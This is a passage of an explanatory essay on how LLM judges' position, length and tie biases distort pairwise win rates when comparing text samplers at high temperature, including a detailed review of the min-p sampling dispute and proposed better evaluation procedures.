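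Setting the judge's temperature to 0 reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But a repeatable verdict can still depend on something arbitrary. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt for 10 of the tasks without changing its meaning, the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. In Zarei and colleagues' tests at temperature 0, adding the "Equal" option changed the winner in 10% to 24% of the comparisons where a judge named a winner both with and without that option.

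Yagubyan also reports first-position bias, because answer A won most of the runs on 21 of 29 tasks when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since GPT-4o-mini had written all the A answers and, as Yagubyan acknowledges, may have preferred its own writing. The paper also describes the order as randomised but treats answer A as the first one shown, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

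Repeating a comparison reduces chance variation but not position bias. Yagubyan found that a majority vote over 11 runs matched the verdict from all 50 runs about 95% of the time. But if two equal texts always appear in the same order and the first has a 69% chance of winning each run, it will win a majority of 11 runs about 91% of the time, so voting makes the verdict more biased as well as more stable. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave nearly identical verdicts when they repeated a prompt, but only 76% to 80% of its verdicts stayed the same when they changed the order of the texts.

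### What randomising the order can repair

Randomising the order keeps slot bias from favouring either text on average, so two texts of equal quality each have the correct expected win rate of 50%. Each verdict still depends on the slot and on chance.

A judge can have almost no average position bias and still change its verdicts when the two texts swap places. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B each chose the first and second slots about equally often. After a swap, Claude Sonnet 4 kept 87% of its verdicts, while Qwen3-32B kept only 68%.

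Position bias also makes real differences harder to detect, even when the order is randomized. Suppose A is slightly better, with a quality term of 0.2. A judge with no position bias would choose it 55.0% of the time. The expected win rate falls to 54.3% with a position term of 0.8, and to 52.1% with the 1.98 estimated for DeepSeek-V3.1. Detecting the difference in the last case would take more than five times as many judgments as with an unbiased judge, or a little over twice as many if every pair is judged in both orders. If the quality term is zero, more comparisons only bring the win rate closer to 50%, even if one text is better in a way the judge can't perceive.

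Random order also leaves the length term in place, because a text has the same length in either position. Suppose one sampler's broken texts are always longer, and the judge has a length term of 0.79 and a position term of 0.8. That sampler would win 83% of comparisons when its text comes first and just under 50% when it comes second. Its expected win rate in random order would be 66%, although neither sampler's text is better.

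## How uninformative verdicts add up to a win rate

Suppose samplers A and B answer the same prompts at high temperature. A produces coherent text on 30% of prompts and B on 20%, and A's success on a prompt is independent of B's. The judge then sees four kinds of pair. If coherent text always beats broken text and all other pairs split evenly, A wins 55% of comparisons:

| Pair | Share of prompts | A wins | Points added to A's win rate |
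|---|---|---|---|
| Only A coherent | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% | always | 24 |
| Only B coherent | 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% | never | 0 |
| Both coherent | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% | half the time | 3 |
| Both broken | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% | half the time | 28 |

Just over half of A's score comes from pairs in which both texts are broken. In the earlier choice model, a position term of 0.8 would make the first text win 69% of those pairs. If A's text always came first, these pairs would add 38.6 points instead of 28, and A would score 65.6%. If A's text always came second, they would add 17.4 points and A would score 44.4%, so the order of presentation alone would reverse the ranking.

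Randomising the order restores A's expected score to 55%, but 56% of the verdicts still don't measure quality. Randomising also wouldn't remove the effect of a preference for longer text. If B's broken texts are always longer and win 69% of broken pairs, A scores 44.4% in any order.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that arbitrary verdicts on close pairs do less harm than critics suppose, because they partly average out. Six judge models compared school reading passages that teachers had ranked for ease of understanding. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs when the order of the two passages was switched, while GPT-5.4-nano kept 78%. Yet their final rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers', at 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma's verdicts on passages of very different difficulty were enough to recover most of the ranking.

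The example fits this argument, since the 38% of pairs with exactly one coherent text are enough to put A ahead. But such pairs have to be common enough, and Brocai and Becker point out that uniformly weak answers leave little difference to detect. If a higher temperature cut the samplers' coherence rates to 3% and 2%, both texts would be incoherent in 95% of pairs and A's win rate would be 50.5%.

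### The same score for good and bad samplers

Write $a$ and $b$ for the shares of prompts on which A and B are coherent. Under the assumptions of the first table, A's win rate is

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b).$$

This holds even if the samplers tend to fail on the same prompts, because the share of pairs with only A coherent minus the share with only B coherent is always $a-b$. The win rate therefore depends on the difference between the samplers and not on how good either one is:

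| A coherent | B coherent | Both broken | A's win rate, random order | A always first | A always second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 2% | 55% | 55.4% | 54.6% |
| 60% | 50% | 20% | 55% | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| 30% | 20% | 56% | 55% | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| 12% | 2% | 86% | 55% | 71.4% | 38.6% |

A reader who sees only "55%" can't tell these four cases apart. A score of 50% can likewise describe two samplers that almost always work or two that almost never do. Any win rate has this limitation, including one between two excellent chatbots. The widening gap between the last two columns, however, comes only from broken pairs, because those columns apply the 69% position bias only to them.

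Votes by people show the same separation between preference and acceptability. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena, all on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. They describe a voter who sees answers of quality $q_A$ and $q_B$ and has a minimum standard $r$:

$$\text{“both are bad” if } \max(q_A, q_B) < r, \text{ otherwise the better answer wins.}$$

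Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month because people were judging more harshly. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. A ranking based only on decisive votes would not have shown the change.

As in Franca and Tong's tournament, scoring can discard a separate label for two bad answers. *CoArena* (2026), an evaluation system for AI agents, records "both unacceptable" separately because the label describes quality, but counts it as a tie when calculating ratings.

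### How ties pull scores towards 50%

Suppose the judge in the example can declare ties, and does so whenever both texts are coherent or both are broken. A now wins 24% of comparisons, loses 14% and ties 62%. With each tie counted as half a win, A again scores 55%, although it wins 63.2% of the decided comparisons. If $t$ is the share of ties and $d$ is the share of decided comparisons that A wins, then

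$$W = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-t)\,(d-\tfrac{1}{2}).$$

A's lead of 13.2 points shrinks to 5 here. At the 93% tie rate that compressed MiniMax-M3's Elo ratings, even a method that won every decided comparison would score only 53.5%.

Counting a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that the two methods are equally good, which it may not be. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 160,000 comparisons by people, of which 30% to 40% were ties. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings made them better at predicting later results, by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms on average.

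Ties were also about 37% more likely on very easy questions, while the gap between the models' ratings made little difference. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because both models tend to succeed on such questions. At very high temperatures, ties could instead occur because both samplers fail. Those ties would show that the temperature was too high for both samplers, but not that they would perform equally well at a lower one.

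### How many comparisons a small lead needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. Applied to a win rate, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,v}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the distance from 50% and $v$ is the variance of a single verdict. The two $z$ values set the error rates. They are 1.96 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 for 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real difference four times in five.

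A win-or-loss verdict has a variance of about 0.25 when the win rate is near 50%, so distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% takes roughly 780 independent verdicts. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are just enough. With 100 prompts, only win rates of about 64% or more can be reliably distinguished from 50%.

These numbers apply to any win rate, but broken pairs can make the lead much smaller. With coherence rates of 3% and 2%, the expected win rate is 50.5%. That lead over 50% is a tenth of the lead at 55%, so detecting it takes a hundred times as many verdicts, or about 78,000.

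Forced choices also add noise. In the 30% and 20% example, the expected win rate is 55% whether the judge declares a tie or picks at random on the 62% of pairs with no difference in coherence. But declaring ties reduces the variance from about 0.25 to 0.0925, so establishing that win rate takes about 290 prompts, nearly 500 fewer than if the judge picks at random.

### What repeated judging can and cannot fix

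A researcher short of prompts might ask the judge about each pair several times. Miller separates the variance of an average score into a part that repetition reduces and a part that it doesn't. For $n$ prompts judged $K$ times each,

$$\text{Var}(\hat{W}) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\text{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\Big).$$

For a win rate, $x$ is the judge's probability of choosing A on a given prompt, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its verdicts on that prompt. In the example with forced choices, $\text{Var}(x)$ is 0.0925 and the average of $\sigma^2$ is 0.155, provided that each repeat is a fresh coin toss on the undecided pairs. Detecting the 55% win rate then requires the following:

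| Judgments per pair | Prompts | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 780 |
| 2 | 530 | 1,070 |
| 4 | 410 | 1,650 |
| Unlimited | 290 | – |

Repetition reduces the number of prompts needed but increases the number of judgments. At least 290 prompts are still needed, because repetition doesn't remove the variation in which prompts each sampler happened to answer coherently.

Repeated verdicts on the same pair may not be independent, either. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) notes that at temperature 0, repeated evaluations can be identical or nearly so. If a judge always makes the same arbitrary choice on a pair of incoherent texts, repeating the comparison can't average that choice out, so the study still needs about 780 prompts.

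Counting repeated judgments as independent evidence makes a result look more precise than it is. Four judgments on each of 200 prompts give 800 verdicts, which would have a margin of error of 3.4 points if they were independent. The correct margin in the example is 5.0 points if the repeats are fresh coin tosses, and 6.9 if the judge always repeats its first verdict on a prompt.

A budget is usually better spent on new prompts than on repeating the same ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found the same trade-off on a multiple-choice test with no judge. Running every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget mainly on more questions and then on different prompt wordings.

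Even unlimited prompts don't remove a judge's own bias. *CyclicJudge* (2026) shows this with a formula for the variance of an average score. With $n$ prompts, $m$ generated answers per prompt and $J$ judges drawn from a panel of $N$, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(V_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{1}{m}\Big(V_{\text{answer}} + \frac{V_{\text{noise}}}{J}\Big)\Big) + \frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{J}\Big(1 - \frac{J-1}{N-1}\Big).$$

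The first part, which shrinks as $n$ grows, covers differences between prompts, differences between answers to the same prompt, and leftover noise. The last part covers differences in bias between judges, and only more judges can reduce it. The formula measures each judge's bias relative to the panel, so it leaves out any bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for longer gibberish.

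### Why a fixed opponent may give a different order

Suppose the judge compares A and B with a fixed opponent C instead of with each other, and C is coherent on a share $c$ of prompts. Under the same assumptions, A scores $\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(a-c)$ and B scores $\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(b-c)$. A's score is 5 points higher than B's whatever the value of $c$. If C is always coherent, A scores 15% and B scores 10%.

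That result depends on the judge having transitive preferences, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. This might not hold for broken texts. Suppose A's texts repeat themselves, B's are word salad in one language and C's mix several scripts. A judge might prefer A to B for being more predictable, B to C for sticking to one language, and C to A for not repeating itself. If the preferred text wins 60% of the time in each pairing, then against C, B scores 60% and A scores 40%, although A beats B directly.

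This cycle is invented, but judges do show non-transitive preferences on ordinary answers. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used answers that 20 chat models gave to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo each judged every pair twice in each order, at temperature 0. The researchers averaged each judge's preferences for a pair and counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

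GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when it judged three models of clearly different strength, and on 8.5% when the three were similar in strength. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 21% to 23% of instructions, however much the models differed in strength.

Many of these cases involved ties rather than full cycles, because a judge that prefers A to B but calls both equal to C also counts as non-transitive. When Xu and colleagues dropped the tie range, GPT-4-Turbo's figures fell to 0.25% and 2.9%.

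Position bias explains part of the problem. For the three similar models, 67 of GPT-4-Turbo's 68 non-transitive cases came from the 588 instructions on which swapping the order of the responses reversed at least one preference, and one came from the other 217. Asking the judge to reason before answering made its preferences less dependent on order but more than doubled the non-transitive cases, to 153.

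Answer order also affects newer judges more when the comparison is harder. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* counted how many of a judge's 30 verdicts on six answers, with each pair judged in both orders, would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the average was 1.1 in the easy version and 4.1 in the hard version, where one model wrote all the answers. Verdicts that changed with the order account for at least 3.75 of the 4.1, since each pair with such a change needs at least one correction.

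Non-transitive preferences on single instructions don't necessarily reverse an overall ranking. Averaged over all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among the 20 models contained no cycle. A cycle appeared only when Xu and colleagues had each pair of responses judged once, in random order, as AlpacaEval does. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat then beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

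Even without a cycle, the size of a lead can depend on the opponent. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the competing models, won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. If the preferences were consistent, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

Xu and colleagues also used each of the 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent. Only 20% of models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because a win rate over 805 instructions can have a margin of error of up to about 3.5 points. Comparing every model with every other improved agreement with Chatbot Arena's human rankings only slightly, raising the rank correlation from 0.950 to 0.964 with length control.

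*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that researchers have studied cycles in voting since Condorcet's work in 1785, and that they are common when the options are nearly equal. Cycles are probably more likely among broken texts, since the texts may differ little in quality and the order in which they are shown may have a large effect on the verdict. No published study appears to have measured transitivity on broken texts.

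The problem also arises in comparisons of samplers. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) criticise an evaluation that compared every sampler with untruncated sampling at temperature 1. Citing Xu and colleagues, they argue that we can't reliably infer from this evaluation how min-p compares with top-p. Their claim goes further than the evidence on chat models, because large differences between those models mostly remained when the opponent changed. But a lead of a point or two could easily depend on the opponent.

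A fixed opponent can waste comparisons even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested 22 models as fixed opponents on 750 prompts. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat all the others on about 500 prompts, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts couldn't distinguish the other models. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the ranking based on o3 correlated at 0.82 with the ranking from all pairings. The best opponent, the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B, reached 0.96.

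Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the models get different verdicts against the same opponent. Averaged over pairs of models, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the opponent, and 61% were with the opponent that produced the most informative prompts. They estimate that if one model does better on 55% of the informative prompts, detecting its lead takes 617 of them, or 1,012 prompts in total with the best opponent and 1,372 with o3. They used a one-sided test, which needs fewer prompts than the two-sided test behind the figure of 780.

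This measure could mislead when the opponent's text is broken. In the example, A and B are both broken on 56% of prompts. A fluent opponent beats both of them there, so those prompts correctly count as uninformative. If the opponent is broken too and the judge picks at random each time, A and B get different verdicts on half of those prompts. The measure would then wrongly count 28% of all prompts as informative.

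## The dispute over min-p sampling

The best-documented argument about judge win rates for samplers concerns min-p, which removes tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one. Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the evidence and concluded that it does not support the claim.

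The two sides disagree less than it seems. Nguyen and colleagues mostly compare samplers at the same high temperature, where min-p often produces readable text and top-p doesn't. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly ask whether min-p beats other samplers when each uses its best settings, which are usually at ordinary temperatures.

### The judge's scores

The main judge test used a creative-writing version of AlpacaEval. An open-weight chat model, openchat-3.5-0106, wrote the texts. GPT-4 Turbo compared each one with a text from a fixed opponent, which was the same model at temperature 1 with no truncation. These are some of the 39 results that Nguyen and colleagues list in the revised version of their paper:

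| Sampler | Temperature | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled (%) | Average length | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-p (0.1) | 1.5 | 56.54 | 58.12 | 1,852 | 696 |
| Min-p (0.1), another random seed | 1.5 | 52.86 | 53.84 | 1,856 | 699 |
| Min-p (0.05) | 1 | 52.01 | 55.07 | 1,808 | 697 |
| Min-p (0.1) | 1 | 50.14 | 53.24 | 1,793 | 695 |
| Top-p (0.98) | 1 | 50.43 | 53.00 | 1,834 | 697 |
| Top-p (0.9) | 1 | 50.07 | 52.57 | 1,815 | 692 |
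| Top-p (0.8) | 1.5 | 24.21 | 17.65 | 5,258 | 95 |
| Top-p (0.9) | 1.5 | 2.06 | 0.93 | 6,139 | 97 |
| Top-p (0.98) | 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3,125 | 97 |

With about 700 comparisons, a win rate has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so the test could not distinguish min-p from top-p at temperature 1. At temperature 1.5, the gap between them is far larger than the margin of error. The opponent's texts were fluent and top-p's were almost certainly incoherent, and judges get such comparisons right nearly every time. For this model, the scores are good evidence that min-p kept the text readable at 1.5 and that top-p, at its usual thresholds, did not.

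In these results, length control did not raise the win rates of long, incoherent texts by attributing their losses to length. Top-p's texts at temperature 1.5 were on average 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the opponent's, but the correction lowered their win rates or left them at zero.

The paper's shorter summary table leaves top-p's entry blank at temperature 1.5, although the full list has four results for it, and gives untruncated sampling a win rate of 53.18%. That win rate is hard to believe. Top-p at 0.98 cuts off only the least likely 2% of the probability and won none of its 97 comparisons, so cutting off nothing should not beat the opponent. The full list has no entry for untruncated sampling at 1.5, so readers can't check the figure against a text length or a margin of error.

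Min-p's highest score, 56.54%, is also uncertain. The same setting scored 52.86% with another random seed, and the margin of error around that second score includes 50%. The list contains 17 results for min-p. If all 17 settings were equal to the opponent and the results were independent, the best would score about 53.4% by chance. The top score is higher than that, so min-p at 1.5 may have a real lead over the opponent, but probably one smaller than 6.5 points.

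### Objections to the judge test

Schaeffer and colleagues criticized the version that ICLR's reviewers read for not naming the judge or the model that wrote the texts, not explaining how the researchers had chosen the settings, and giving no margins of error. They also objected to the fixed opponent, because comparing min-p directly with top-p would have taken the same number of judgments.

The scores chosen for the original summary table also favoured min-p. At temperature 1, the table gave the higher of two scores for min-p (52.01, not 50.14) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07, not 50.43), which put min-p ahead by 1.94 points. Using the higher score for both samplers reduces the lead to 1.58 points, and using the lower for both reduces it to 0.07. The selection was a fault in the reporting, but the test could not distinguish any of these leads from zero.

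Min-p received about twice as much tuning as top-p and about ten times as much as untruncated sampling. Testing more settings gives a sampler more chances of a lucky score. Only five of top-p's results come from temperatures at which it still worked. If every setting had been equal to the opponent, the best of those five would have scored about 52.2% by chance, and the best of 17 min-p settings about 53.4%. The extra tuning could therefore explain a min-p lead of about one percentage point when each sampler is judged by its best setting.

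The objection to the fixed opponent, that judges' preferences are non-transitive, matters most for leads of that size and can hardly explain a gap between 56% and 2%. Direct comparisons would also show the judge two broken texts at a high enough temperature, a drawback the critics do not discuss.

Nguyen and colleagues fixed much of this in the revised paper. They named both models, added margins of error and the number of comparisons, and changed top-p's score to 50.43. They kept the fixed opponent, arguing that it gives every sampler a consistent reference. They also defend comparing samplers at the same temperature, because users commonly pick a temperature and keep it.

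Some of the new margins are too narrow. The 95% margin listed for top-p at 0.8 and temperature 1.5 is 4.4 points, but that is one standard error for 95 comparisons. The correct margin is about 8.7 points, which doesn't change the conclusion that top-p did badly.

### The first human study

Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate the quality and diversity of stories by Llama 3 70B from 1 to 10. They tested three temperatures, each with a strict and a loose truncation setting, and kept the answers of 54 people who passed attention checks. In the original paper, they wrote that min-p "consistently scored higher" than top-p in all settings.

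Schaeffer and colleagues traced this claim to a single statistical test that pooled all the data. The strict setting for top-p was 0.1, which makes the output nearly the same every time. Its stories scored only 1.8 to 2.4 for diversity, which pulled down top-p's average. The original paper had also left out the ratings for untruncated sampling, a third of the data.

The critics then ran 12 separate tests on the loose settings. Each asked whether min-p's average was higher than that of one other sampler, on one scale and at one temperature. Five of the 12 were significant at the usual 5% level. Running 12 tests makes false alarms more likely, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests:

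$$\frac{0.05}{12} \approx 0.0042$$

Only one result passed. At temperature 3, people rated min-p's stories higher in quality than those from untruncated sampling ($p = 0.001$).

The correction is strict, so a difference that fails it may still be real. Min-p had the highest average on both scales at all three temperatures in the loose settings, though often by a small margin. Both sides' analyses are also weak because everyone read the same three stories for each setting, so the tests mainly show what readers thought of those stories. Recruiting more readers would not show whether the sampler's next three stories would be as good.

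The study did not test fully collapsed text either. Stories sampled without truncation at temperature 3 averaged 6.8 for quality. Readers had given 7 or 8 to one that contains the phrase "water cascader down massive cavern". Nguyen and colleagues later quoted this story and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 to rate the passage. The models gave it 3 or 4, and they rated min-p's more coherent excerpts at about 7 to 8.5. In this informal check, the AI judges penalised incoherence that people had overlooked.

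### The second human study

After the critics raised these problems, Nguyen and colleagues ran a new study with different software. Readers got one complete story per setting, more time, and instructions to penalise incoherence. The reported averages are consistent with about 30 readers. They gave the following scores for quality:

| Temperature | Untruncated (rated twice) | Top-p (0.9) | Top-p (0.95) | Min-p (0.1) | Min-p (0.05) |
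|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43, 7.20 | 6.67 | 7.20 | 7.57 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 1.03, 1.30 | 7.37 | 1.37 | 7.50 | 6.03 |
| 3 | 1.03, 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.03 | 5.80 | 1.27 |

Min-p has a large lead only over the looser top-p setting at temperature 2 and over the stricter one at temperature 3. At both temperatures, its stories scored lower than at temperature 1. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore argue that min-p offers nothing to someone who wants the best text. The best scores for the three samplers were 7.57, 7.43 and 7.37, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3.

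Higher temperatures might still be worthwhile if they made stories more varied without lowering quality too much. The paper's highest diversity score, 7.80 for min-p (0.05) at temperature 2, seems to show this. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the published data give 5.80, which is lower than the same sampler's 6.63 at temperature 1. The revised paper still has 7.80. It is also unclear what a diversity score means when readers see only one story per setting.

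Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to the order of operations, because they found that the first study's software applied temperature after truncation. This can't be the whole explanation. Untruncated sampling has no truncation step to reorder, yet its quality score at temperature 3 fell from 6.8 in the first study to about 1 in the second. A default setting in the first study's software may have applied truncation anyway, but the paper doesn't mention one.

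Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that min-p's quality at high temperatures may be lower than what ordinary temperatures can achieve. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly suggest a benefit at higher temperatures, though the text is worse overall. They also object that Nguyen's team made substantial changes after peer review had ended, including the added ratings and the new study, so no reviewer checked them. Nguyen's team announced some of the changes in a public comment, and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p.

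### Tests with right answers

Accuracy tests, which need no judge, show the same pattern. These are Nguyen and colleagues' results for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on school mathematics problems from a test called GSM8K:

| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.09% | 35.18% |
| 1 | 27.67% | 30.86% |
| 1.5 | 0.68% | 18.42% |
| 2 | 0.00% | 6.21% |

At temperature 1.5, min-p solved 27 times as many problems as top-p, but only about half as many as it did at 0.7. On four-option graduate-level science questions at temperature 3, min-p scored 24.55% and top-p 0.46%. Guessing would score 25%. Min-p evidently still produced readable answers, but they were no more accurate than guesses.

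Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much larger test on GSM8K. They tested the base and chat versions of nine models at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They tried six thresholds for each truncation sampler, then compared the best score each sampler reached after the same number of attempts. The choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 versions, and top-p did better on the other three. A second run, with a prompt format the min-p authors had asked for, gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better on two Gemma 2 chat models.

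Many models did best at low temperatures, so this comparison mostly excludes the conditions in which text becomes incoherent. The comparison is good evidence against using min-p to raise a model's best score on school mathematics, but it doesn't contradict the finding that text degrades more slowly with min-p than with top-p as temperature rises.

### Pairs in which both texts were broken

The critics faulted the design and reporting of the judge test. They did not test whether a judge can compare two incoherent texts, and that problem hardly arose in the main judge test because the opposing text was fluent. The dispute is therefore not direct evidence that judges fail when both texts are incoherent.

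A supplementary experiment by Nguyen and colleagues came closer. GPT-4o (GPT-4 in the paper's list of settings) compared min-p's stories directly with top-p's, at temperatures up to 5. The stories came from two small models and answered three prompts. The judge saw each pair in random order, scored both stories from 0 to 10 on five qualities, and had to name an overall winner, with no option to declare a tie. These are the average scores at temperature 3:

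| Model | Creativity, min-p | Creativity, top-p | Narrative flow, min-p | Narrative flow, top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 2.12 | 1.92 | 1.19 | 1.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.78 | 1.59 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

At temperature 5, both samplers scored below 1.3. Many of these pairs must have consisted of two broken stories, and GPT-4o had to pick a winner each time. But Nguyen and colleagues report only the average scores, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o consistently preferred one sampler or one position. They planned to publish the full results, including the order of each pair, which could help answer this.

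The scores are more informative here than a win rate would be, because they show that GPT-4o rated both samplers' stories as very poor. Min-p scored slightly higher on all five qualities at temperature 3, by 0.12 to 0.33 points. The averages imply only about 27 comparisons per model, and the paper gives no margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance.

### How later papers test extreme temperatures

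Two later papers propose samplers that select the same tokens at any temperature. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Top-nσ*, keep every token whose score is within $n$ standard deviations of the highest score:

$$V_{n\sigma} = \{\, i : u_i \ge \max_j u_j - n\sigma \,\}$$

Dividing every score by the temperature scales the standard deviation $\sigma$ and the gaps between scores by the same factor, so the set of tokens kept stays the same. *Min-$k$ Sampling* sorts the scores, finds a steep drop near the top, and discards the tokens below it. Temperature then affects only the choice among the remaining tokens.

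The top-nσ paper used the same kind of judge test as the min-k paper, with greedy output as the fixed opponent on 500 writing prompts, but its judge was DeepSeek-V3 instead of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. These are the win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent:

| Sampler | DeepSeek-V3, T=1 | DeepSeek-V3, T=1.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, T=1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, T=3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p (0.9) | 53.40 | 7.00 | 49.60 | 0.00 |
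| Min-p (0.1) | 53.60 | 54.00 | 53.40 | 51.60 |
| Top-nσ | 56.40 | 52.90 | 52.40 | 51.40 |
| Min-k | – | – | 58.60 | 53.60 |

These results support both sides of the min-p dispute. As in the story comparisons by Tan and colleagues, min-p's win rate held up at temperatures where top-p's fell sharply. But min-p's win rate hardly changed as the temperature rose, so the judges found no improvement in quality from the extra randomness.

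At the highest temperatures, the researchers judged only the samplers they expected to stay coherent. Tang and colleagues report win rates at temperatures 3 and 10 only for top-nσ, and the later paper reports them at 5 and 10 only for top-nσ and min-k. This is a sensible use of a judge, but it leaves the samplers whose text becomes incoherent unranked.

The remaining differences are small. At temperature 10, top-nσ won 55.4% of comparisons in one paper and 50.0% in the other, each with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. In the min-k paper's human evaluation, readers preferred min-k in 75 of 200 pairs and top-nσ in 67, and called the other 58 ties. The difference was not statistically significant.

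For reasoning tasks, both papers check answers against a key, so they can test every sampler at high temperatures. The results still depend on the set-up. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K at temperature 2, top-p at 0.9 scored 0% in the top-nσ paper and 46.6% in the min-k paper, while min-p scored 63.7% and 62.7%. The same sampler, model and temperature may therefore give broken text in one study and mostly usable text in another, and neither paper explains the difference for top-p.

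*Min-$k$ Sampling* also describes a judge-based test that doesn't compare two texts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp marked the point at which an answer became incoherent, and the researchers measured how much of the answer came after it. On 128 GSM8K problems, that share was near 100% for both top-p and min-p at temperatures of 2 and above, and below 10% for min-k even at temperature 10. The min-p result is hard to reconcile with the 62.7% of problems that min-p solved at temperature 2, because an answer that is gibberish almost from the start would rarely end with the right number. Either the two tests used different models or settings, or the judge marked the collapse far too early.

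## Better ways to compare samplers at high temperature

A win rate combines how often a sampler produces readable text with whether people would prefer that text to another sampler's. A better procedure measures the two separately, starting with readability. Researchers have tested most of the steps, but no published study appears to have combined them all on high-temperature text.

### Check each text for coherence

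The first step is to grade each text on its own as readable or broken, and to report the share that is readable at each temperature. In the earlier example, where the samplers are coherent on 30% and 20% of prompts, they differ only in this share. Detecting that difference takes about 290 prompts and no pairwise comparisons.

Some of the checking is easy to do with software. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on school mathematics problems and ten-option exam questions, and counted wrong responses that ran to the token limit or contained no answer that a program could find. On the exam questions, without truncation sampling, the share of such responses rose by 26 to 78 percentage points between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3 for six models and moved by at most 11 points for the other seven.

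A response that hits the limit isn't always broken. One model hit it on 47% of exam questions at temperature 0.7. La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1 label 152 responses without knowing their temperatures. Among the Llama-3.1 responses that had hit the limit, it labeled all those from temperature 1.3 degenerate and all those from 0.7 coherent but cut off. Stories need a reader or a judge even more, because they have no final answer for a program to find.

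Using a judge costs one call per text, and its mistakes distort the pass rate. If it passes a share $s$ of coherent texts and a share $f$ of broken ones, the true rate $p$ follows from the observed one:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = s\,p + f(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - f}{s - f}$$

A judge that passes 95% of coherent texts and 20% of broken ones would pass 42.5% and 35% of the two samplers' texts, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 7.5. Researchers can estimate $s$ and $f$ by having people label a sample of texts. The sample should include texts from each sampler, because a judge may miss mild incoherence more often than word salad.

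### Compare preferences only where both texts pass

The judge should then compare only pairs in which both texts are readable. With 500 prompts, the example might produce these results:

| Pair | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 30 | A preferred on 17, B on 13 |
| Only A passes | 120 | No comparison needed |
| Only B passes | 70 | No comparison needed |
| Neither passes | 280 | No comparison made |

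Sampler A wins 57% of the readable pairs, with a margin of error of about 18 points, so the result doesn't show a preference for either sampler. Detecting a true 55% win rate would take about 780 readable pairs, which would require 13,000 prompts. That is expensive, but forcing a choice on the other 280 pairs would only hide the lack of evidence.

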